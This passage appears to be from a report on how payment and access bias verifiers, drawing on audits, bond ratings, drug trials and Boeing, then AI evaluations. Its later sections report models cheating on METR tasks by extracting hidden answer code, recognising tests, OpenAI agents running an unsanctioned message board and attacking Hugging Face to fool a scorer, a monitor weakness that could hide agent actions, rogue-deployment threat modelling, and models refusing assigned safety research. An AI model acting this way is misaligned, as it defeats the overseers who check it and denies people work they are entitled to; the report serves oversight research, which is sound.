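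Pay and friendship may still matter. Each experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six combinations of role and condition, so only a large difference would have shown up. The agents had also spent the first part of the experiment advising one side in a negotiation, which made them more like consultants who later audit a client than auditors who have never worked for it. The SEC rules described earlier treat this kind of advocacy as a threat to independence.

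In another experiment, Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five accounting problems with no clear answer under the rules. They told half the auditors that the company whose accounting they were judging had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second. The first group's own valuations were also more favourable to the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

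### Deliberate distortion and unnoticed bias

These experiments found two different problems. An auditor in Gujarat who wrote down a reading without taking it knew that the report was unreliable, but the agents who valued the company seem mostly to have believed their estimates. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the second problem, in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals who often don't notice how compromised they have become.

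Unnoticed bias can arise in several ways. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman suggest that people who have argued for one side remember its arguments more easily when they later try to be neutral. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* adds that being hired can make an expert feel part of a team, and that tunnel vision can lead the expert to dwell on evidence that helps the team. Similarly, an evaluator who has spent a week with a developer's engineers might think first of innocent explanations for a suspicious transcript, because those are the ones the engineers gave.

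Lying and sincere bias need different remedies. A large enough penalty or a high enough chance of detection can get someone to stop lying. But people who sincerely believe a biased verdict don't think they are doing anything wrong, so the threat of punishment may only make them more careful with the paperwork.

This may explain why rewards for accuracy seemed to help in Gujarat but did not remove the bias in the laboratory. The auditors could measure the true reading, and the reward gave them a reason to do so. The agents had no such measurement available. The rewards also differed in size, and an extra $3 may not motivate much careful thought. If the same holds for AI, paying evaluators for accuracy should improve the honesty of their reported test scores more than their judgment of whether a model meant to cause harm.

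Private estimates are an imperfect test of belief because, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge, some agents may have repeated their public position simply to look consistent. They think this would probably be an even larger concern with working professionals.

### Why disclosure may not cure the problem

In the abstract of their paper, quoted by Decision Science News, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore report that disclosing a conflict of interest "can have perverse effects, and might even increase bias". One reason is that advisers who have admitted a conflict may feel morally free to give more biased advice. Disclosure is the usual response to a conflict because readers who know that the developer paid for an evaluation can allow for some bias.

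Suppose an evaluator finds signs of sabotage in 10 of every 1,000 tasks. If its readers know nothing about its fee, it shades the figure to 8. If it has disclosed the fee, it feels that readers have had fair warning and reports 6. Readers who add 2 to allow for the conflict arrive at 8, which is what they would have believed without any disclosure. Those who skipped the disclosure believe 6. (These numbers are invented. They only show how disclosure could fail even when readers respond to it.)

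Readers also find it hard to adjust by the right amount for a disclosed conflict of interest. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a summary of research for businesses, points to anchoring, in which a number influences people's later estimates even when they have reason to ignore it. A disclosure usually describes the relationship without indicating how much it changed the result. METR's statement that it has reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies is useful, but nobody could use it to calculate how far to correct METR's findings. If the evaluators underestimate their own bias as badly as the agents did, they could not supply the correction either.

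Conflicts of interest should still be disclosed. A reader who knows about a conflict can look for a second opinion, and a firm that would have to disclose an embarrassing relationship may avoid it. But disclosure should not be treated as a substitute for removing the conflict.

### Reasons to expect less bias

An auditor known for false reports may lose clients who want credible ones. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. They also expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few large auditors, though they note that recent American experience shows reputation is unreliable without regulatory oversight. But a plant that only needs to satisfy the regulator may prefer an auditor known for leniency, so reputation helps most when the people who rely on the audit also choose the auditor.

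Liability is another safeguard missing from most of the experiments. Real accountants can be sued or prosecuted for a bad judgment, but participants in the studies by Moore and colleagues could not. Some researchers think this threat is enough to offset the client's influence. Moore and colleagues doubt that the two pressures happen to balance, since the client's displeasure is immediate and a lawsuit is distant and unlikely. The Gujarat audits give some support to this doubt, because the auditors risked losing their certificates and most still seem to have considered the risk small enough to ignore.

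These results show little sign that professional training helps. Neither age nor years of experience made a difference among the Big Four auditors. According to Pacific Standard, the forensic experts' scores did not vary with their experience or specialty either. When the researchers later asked who was most open to this kind of bias, the experts tended to name people unlike themselves. Those in public service suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

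Still, the effect is sometimes small or absent. The Big Four auditors who thought the company had hired them still rejected its accounting 71% of the time. They may have been unusually wary, because the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a criminal conviction. In another experiment, experts judged how well police had interviewed a child. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* reports that the side that hired them influenced some of their judgments but not others, and was more likely to matter when the evidence was not blatantly flawed. Similarly, an evaluator who sees a model delete its own logs will probably report it whoever is paying, but the client is more likely to influence the evaluator's judgment when the transcript is ambiguous.

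### How far the results carry over to AI

None of these experiments tested people who evaluate AI systems, so applying them to AI depends on how similar the work is. Several features of AI evaluation suggest that the bias could be at least as strong:

- There are few leading developers, so an evaluation firm that loses one may lose a large part of its business.
- The developer controls access to unreleased models, which gives even an unpaid evaluator a reason to keep it happy.
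- Many of the most important questions, such as whether a model acted deliberately, require judgment and have no agreed answer.
- Nobody routinely repeats a random sample of an evaluator's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Other features of AI evaluation should weaken the bias toward a paying client. Scripts can score many tests automatically, which leaves the evaluator less room for leniency, though choosing the tests still takes judgment. After a model's release, outside researchers can test the public version and may embarrass an evaluator who missed an obvious problem, unless the guardrails on that version hide it.

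Some evaluators also have backers who worry about the dangers of AI, and these evaluators might lean towards alarming conclusions. The forensic experiment included experts on both sides, and its results give no reason to think that only the defence's experts were biased. Replacing a developer's money with a campaign group's could change the direction of the bias without removing it.

Researchers could test this directly by adapting the forensic experiment. They could give a hundred experienced evaluators the same transcripts, some with planted sabotage, and tell half that the developer had hired them and half that an insurer had. The difference in how often the two groups passed the model would measure the client's effect. The researchers could then offer a substantial reward for an accurate private verdict. If the difference shrank, at least some evaluators had been slanting their reports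 on purpose.

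## Records from finance, aviation, medicine and factory inspection

Apart from the Gujarat trial, the experiments on paid judges were short, and nobody in them risked a career. Auditors who have worked for the same client for ten years might become more loyal to it than a forensic expert does after fifteen minutes with a lawyer. They might also know its business well enough to catch problems that a newcomer would miss. Researchers have studied the records of working professionals to find out which effect is stronger.

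Such records are hard to interpret because clients and auditors choose each other. If companies that buy a lot of consulting from their auditors have more errors in their accounts, the fees may have made the auditors lenient, but troubled companies may also need more consulting. Researchers can sometimes separate these explanations by comparing two verifiers who judged the same thing, or one verifier before and after a known change in who paid it. Both comparisons were possible in the American credit rating business in the 1970s.

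### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The rival agencies Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P) originally charged investors for these grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, both agencies graded the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

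Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. A change in the economy or in a company's prospects should have affected both agencies' ratings of a bond, so Moody's ratings could serve as the benchmark for S&P's.

Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's, but afterwards they rose to match them. Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, either because the issuer was likely to pay a higher fee or because the issuer had weaker credit and so had more to gain from a good rating.

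The source of pay seems to have changed the ratings, but higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switch and argued that a contract with the issuer should give an agency more confidential information. He found that when issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic, the companies later earned higher profits. Those agencies also became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults. An agency could have become both more favorable to issuers and better informed.

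Better information doesn't easily explain the whole rise, since confidential facts should lower some ratings as well as raise others, although issuers with good news may have been keener to share it. It is an even weaker explanation for the findings in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015). From 2001 to 2010, two shareholders together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Moody's rated companies in which those shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did, and the effect grew with the size and length of the investment. Kedia and colleagues concluded that Moody's was not simply better informed about these companies. An AI evaluator that charges developers nothing could have a similar problem if it shares a large backer with one of them.

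The bias also seems to shift when the rating agencies' main source of revenue changes. According to a summary by the journal Review of Finance, one study found that agencies gave the most optimistic ratings to whichever class of bonds earned them the most. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance (securities backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages) as from corporate bonds, but by 2009 they earned more from corporate bonds.

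### Enron, consulting fees and rotation

Companies had long paid for their own financial audits, and the collapse of Enron drew attention to the other services they bought from their auditors. Enron, an energy trading company, used partnerships to keep large debts off its balance sheet, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

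Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had stopped auditing and lost nearly all its staff.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars accounting firms from keeping the books, designing the financial systems or running the internal audit of a listed company they audit. It also makes a committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor.

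The statistical evidence that consulting fees compromised auditors was weaker than the Enron case might suggest. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services showed more signs of manipulating their profits. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that this result depended heavily on how researchers measured manipulation. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between these fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a struggling company might fail.

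Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts and found no consistent link between these corrections and the fees auditors earned for designing information systems. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors made fewer corrections. The tax work may have taught the auditors something useful, although careful companies may also be more likely to buy tax advice.

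None of these studies can rule out an effect on audits. Serious errors seldom become public, so researchers must use indirect signs of a bad audit. The fees a company has already paid may also matter less than those its auditor hopes to earn. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of research on several kinds of audit, concludes that monitors tend to be more lenient when they can sell the client other services and when they have a longstanding relationship with the client.

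Legislators have tried to limit long relationships between auditors and clients by requiring rotation. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead partner on an audit to hand over after five years, and European Union rules generally make listed companies change the whole firm after ten. A new auditor looks at the accounts afresh but does not know the client. Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) found that companies with long-serving auditors made fewer extreme accounting adjustments, which suggests that knowing the client matters. But companies with clean accounts have less reason to change auditors, which could also explain the finding.

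Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) avoided much of this problem by studying partners in China, where the rules set the date of the change. Audit teams made more corrections to clients' accounts in the new partner's first year, as one would expect if fresh eyes help, and also in the departing partner's last year. Partners apparently took more care when they knew that someone else would soon examine their work.

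### Factory audits

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from overseas factories send auditors to look for child labour, unpaid wages and fire hazards. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions.

For *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) obtained the records of 16,795 audits that one large audit company carried out at 5,819 factories between 2004 and 2009. They compared each factory with itself over time, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. Selection was less of a problem than in financial audits because the brands nearly always decided whether they or the factory would pay, and the audit company assigned its staff by language, availability and qualifications.

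The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Several features of an audit changed that number:

| Change in the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team has men and women instead of only men | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more of the company's courses | 2% more |
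| The factory gets no warning of the audit | No clear difference |

Training could make more difference than who paid for the inspection. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses would report about one more violation, while a team paid by the factory would report only 0.6 fewer. More experience also led teams to report more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before.

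The effect of pay in the factory study looks small compared with the effect in Gujarat, where auditors paid by the plants passed most of the readings that exceeded legal limits. One possible reason is that the Gujarat plants also chose their auditors. In the factory study, a single company did all the audits, so the records could not show what happens when a factory looks for a more lenient firm. A client's power to choose its verifier may matter more than the fee, although the two settings differ in many other ways.

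Counts of reported violations also miss anything the auditors left out. Auditors have told Human Rights Watch that they were asked to delete findings, or to pass on the serious ones orally or in separate emails. A brand may therefore know about violations that aren't in a factory's audit report.

A second set of records allows a comparison of auditors with different employers. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) includes a study, done with Short and Toffel, of about 11,000 audits for a global clothing brand. The brand's own employees did 28% of the audits, and outside firms did the rest. Both groups came from outside the factories, but people in the industry tend to trust the outside firms more because a brand might benefit from a supplier's cheap and dangerous practices.

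The brand's employees were tougher auditors than the outside firms, though how much tougher is uncertain. Because the brand tended to send its own people to worse factories, Palmarozzo and her co-authors matched audits by country, year, earlier results and other features. In the matched audits, the employees recorded 57% more new violations than the outside firms. In a model covering all the audits, the gap was only about 20%.

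The study distinguishes "shilling", or covering up for the audited company, from "shirking", or cutting corners to save money. Independence from the factory protects against shilling but not shirking, because an outside firm can save money by looking less carefully and its client may never notice. In countries where the brand's staff and outside firms both did a substantial share of the audits, the outside firms recorded about 21% more new violations. They may have worked harder because the brand could compare the results.

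When a firm sent the same lead auditor back, it recorded 30% fewer new violations than when it sent a different one. A different firm recorded 29% more. These effects of rotation are much larger than the 4% in the earlier study, partly because that study also counted old violations that factories had not fixed. A new firm may also apply different standards, so the old firm may not have missed all of the extra violations.

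Familiarity with a client has advantages too. In a separate chapter on audits of management systems, Palmarozzo found that auditors reported fewer violations when working remotely than in person. The drop was smaller for teams that had visited the site more often before. Familiarity may therefore help auditors when their access is poor, even though it may make them overlook things when they have full access.

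### Drug trials that follow the rules and still favour the sponsor

The factory auditors probably differed in how carefully they worked. In medicine, researchers have found that the sponsor's influence can show up even in studies that are rated as careful.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

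| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

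If half of the studies with other funding had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of industry-funded studies did. The estimate for harms comes from only four papers and is too imprecise to show a difference. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Lundh and colleagues found little sign that companies run sloppier trials, which would have been an obvious explanation. Industry trials did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments, keeping track of those patients, and reporting all outcomes. They did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

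Sponsors can influence a trial before any of these checks apply. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another product from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a flawless trial of this kind may not show doctors whether the drug is better than a competitor's. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways sponsors can influence a trial that the review's authors identified, including how the question is framed, how the data are analyzed and "spin" in the conclusions.

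These comparisons are observational, and companies may prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which could produce more favourable results without any bias. But that is a poor explanation for why industry-sponsored studies more often drew conclusions that went beyond their own data. The pattern is also not universal. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts five studies that found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six that did not.

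### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, insiders knew more than the outsiders who relied on them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, do certification work on its behalf while they stay on Boeing's payroll. The arrangement uses their detailed knowledge of the aircraft, but it makes them answer to both Boeing and the FAA.

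The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, so a single faulty reading could activate it. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

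The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blames both Boeing and the FAA. It found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and the rules did not require it to, according to Business Jet Traveler. The committee also documented several cases in which authorized representatives failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA, and the company did not change the design enough to address them.

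In Boeing's 2016 survey of the representatives, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" from their employer, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA sent Boeing two letters about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure, according to HSToday.

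The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight control software, until after the first crash. It also found that the delegation system did not give enough independence to the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Yet Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with it would have passed the aircraft.

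An outside verifier with less access would probably not have done better. People inside Boeing already knew the most important facts, but those facts did not reach anyone with both the power and the will to act on them. Independence at the regulator was not enough either. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

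Reform has been slow. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's tests of how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure, which the FAA ran before letting the aircraft fly again. The Department of Transportation OIG (2024) later found that changes to the FAA's review process had delayed its handling of undue pressure complaints. It also found that FAA managers who did not know about the open investigations had started a request to give Boeing's representatives more functions.

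These inquiries started from two crashes, so they can't show how often delegation works. The inspector general described the FAA's historical safety record as excellent, and nobody has counted the faults that authorized representatives caught on other aircraft. But the case shows that technical knowledge is of little use to a regulator if the people who have it depend on a company that doesn't want them to share it.

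### Which comparisons hold for AI

Drug trials may be the closest match to AI evaluations. A developer that pays for an evaluation can often influence which tests the evaluator runs, which models it uses for comparison, and how long it has. For example, a developer could compare its new model's rate of sabotage only with its previous model's. Every figure might be correct, and a reviewer who checked how carefully the evaluator had worked would find nothing wrong.

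The evidence from bond ratings is harder to apply to evaluators of AI models, who have far fewer outcomes to learn from. Bond defaults eventually show which ratings were too generous, so Bonsall could test whether the friendlier agency was also the more accurate one. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and successful sabotage may never come to light. If an evaluator claimed that its close relationship with a developer made its judgments more accurate, it could be right, but customers would have little evidence either way.

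The Boeing case applies partly to AI developers. A developer's safety team may also know about a problem long before anyone outside the company does, and managers may decide whether to disclose it. But Boeing's representatives formally acted for a regulator that could refuse certification. AI safety teams often have no such regulator, so moving their members to a separate payroll would not by itself give them anyone to report problems to.

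The closest precedent for embedded evaluators is the corporate monitors whom governments appoint to work inside companies after misconduct. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* links their presence to 18% to 25% fewer violations, but the improvement disappeared after they left. The companies also became less innovative, and remained so. Governments tend to appoint monitors to companies with more severe offences, so the figures may not apply to a developer that invites an evaluator in. Still, the findings suggest that a visit of a few months before a model's release would not permanently change how the developer behaves.

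Rotation would be difficult because so few people can evaluate the most advanced models. The company in the first factory study employed several hundred people, and a brand unhappy with one audit firm could hire another. If only two or three firms can test for sabotage, each will expect its old clients to return and so has reason not to offend them. Developers and regulators could still change the people who lead an evaluation, or have a second team repeat part of the work. The factory records suggest that both would help.

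The speed of AI development weakens one argument against rotation, which is that it discards what the auditor has learned about the client. An accountant's knowledge of a client may stay useful for years, but much of what an evaluator learns about a model loses its value when the next model arrives. Knowledge of the developer's tools, records and staff lasts longer, and losing it would matter most to an evaluator with only a few days of access.

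Audits can also go out of date as a product changes. The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing models. AI models can change much faster, with many updates a year. If each update seems too small to need a new audit, customers could end up relying on an independent audit of a model that has since changed a great deal.

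## What insiders and outsiders have found in AI companies

Outside researchers have audited AI products without permission since at least 2018. In 2026 a few of them also worked inside the companies, with access to unreleased models, staff and code. The researchers were looking for different things, so nobody can rank them by their results. But their reports give an idea of how much a verifier can find with a given level of access, and how much control the company keeps over what the public learns.

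### Audits of products on sale

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They built their own test from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but IBM's was wrong about darker-skinned women 34.7% of the time. The researchers used only the public products and did not need the companies' permission, although Gebru worked for Microsoft's research arm when the paper came out.

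In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test after the companies had released new versions. The companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that bad publicity pushed the named companies to improve, though nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier for comparison. Amazon disputed the method. It stopped letting police use its face recognition software in June 2020, during large protests over police violence, so the audit was at most one of the causes.

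Public access was enough here because the researchers only had to show that a fault existed. With that access alone, they could not determine why the programs failed on some faces, or whether the companies had fixed the general problem or only improved the programs' performance on this kind of photograph.

Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that a rigorous audit of a modern AI system requires more than access to its inputs and outputs. An auditor with only that access has to find faults largely by trial and error, while one with the gradients can search for the inputs most likely to cause a failure. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training methods, documentation and the developer's own test results. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a note from an evaluation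 firm that contributed to the paper, adds that auditors should try to find out why a system behaves as it does.

The argument for white-box access is strongest for claims that a fault is absent. An auditor can prove that the software makes mistakes by finding one photograph it gets wrong, but cannot prove that a model never sabotages its work by reading ten thousand honest transcripts. However, even an auditor who can see every activation needs a reliable way to recognise sabotage in them, and such methods are still immature.

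Developers have since met part of the demand. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some outside testers models with fewer safeguards and direct access to the chain of thought. But by May 2026, Apollo Research (2026) was again asking for white-box access, this time because of "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that can also deceive might behave well whenever it recognises a test.

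### Testing under contract

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had done under a confidentiality agreement. METR does not take fees from AI companies. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a version without the usual guardrails, let it read the model's reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

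The measurement failed because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
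| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR did not trust any of these figures. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so this outside evaluation relied in part on evidence from the company being evaluated.

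OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. OpenAI and METR understood informally that this review would cover only confidential information, and METR reported that it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk if they relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

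The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 are stricter than this informal understanding. Testers must get written approval before they publish. If the model is still unreleased when they want to publish, anything they produced with it also counts as OpenAI's confidential information. If a tester found a serious danger and OpenAI shelved the model because of it, the finding would stay secret unless OpenAI agreed to release it. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result.

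Contracted testers face practical limits too. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that for one kind of hacking test, his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testers can also cause incidents. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the security testing firm Irregular describes incidents during its own evaluations, which typically involve thousands of simulations before a model's release. Irregular knows best what happened in its tests, but it is reviewing its own work.

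### A government tester and a rival

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested the claim in this report's opening example, that a model does not sabotage the work people give it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute simulated an AI company that used models as coding assistants for safety research. It tested four models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and did not confirm any sabotage, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the research.

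The institute also found that both models could distinguish its tests from real use when prompted to do so. This weakens the good result, since a model that would sabotage real work might not do so in a test. British taxpayers fund the institute, but it still needed Anthropic's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

A rival can also be financially independent of the developer. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the safety of the other's public models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, but rated OpenAI's o3 as at least as well behaved overall as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more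 things up.

A rival's praise is usually more credible than its criticism, but in this exchange each company knew that the other was about to publish results on its models, so both had a reason to be polite. Each company also knew its own models much better than its rival's, so its tests may have missed faults peculiar to the rival's models.

### Three investigations with deep access

METR took part in three investigations in 2026 that went well beyond testing a finished model. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein of METR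 and Kaufman of Redwood Research described a pilot in which they stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour.

All three gave the company some form of redaction right, the contractual power to remove material from a verifier's report before publication:

| Investigation | Time | Access | The company's control over the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' internal agents | One month | Each company's most capable internal models, their reasoning, and private information about monitoring and use | Could remove or anonymise its non-public information, or withdraw silently, but could not veto the report |
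| Hugging Face attack | Six days on site, three researchers | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers | Could remove any non-public information |
| OpenAI's monitoring system | Three weeks, two researchers | Code, internal documents, the monitor's settings, and interviews with about a dozen staff | Could remove sensitive information, and the researchers could not disclose these removals on their own |

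The Frontier Risk Report examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them. Part of the evidence came from a separate exercise at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside the company imagining he was an evil version of Claude and working out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught.

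Because companies could leave silently, readers of this report cannot tell a company that withdrew from one that never took part, and the companies with the most to hide had the strongest reason to withdraw. METR also admitted that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This makes the report less useful to a customer or regulator who wants to know which developer is the most careful.

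In the Hugging Face case, METR found that one agent had started the main unsanctioned message board and that about 1,200 agents used it, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

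METR and OpenAI had planned two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them a much larger set. The extra time let the researchers correct at least one mistake. They had thought a word that appeared throughout the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project, but on their third visit they learned it was an agent's name.

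METR also checked whether OpenAI's data were complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It then estimated that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good defence against the selective evidence discussed earlier, since if a developer had left out the worst transcripts, some messages would have no matching action. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the check would miss an agent that was absent from both.

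METR could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had proposed that a full investigation should cover such questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

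METR did not take a fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. Its private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty direct quotations. METR paraphrased some of the others and stated that the report explicitly notes any other important material that OpenAI removed.

The monitoring pilot at OpenAI produced the most detailed findings but made the fewest details public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. Rein and Kaufman found several new weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. They also estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal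 monitoring system*.

OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed all the weaknesses they found that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had not checked the fixes. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word that the weaknesses are gone. The researchers' work covered the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system.

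### Investigators who rely on AI agents

Nobody could have read all the Hugging Face transcripts in six days. Many were several million tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that models process and generate. A transcript of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person about 65 years of full-time work.

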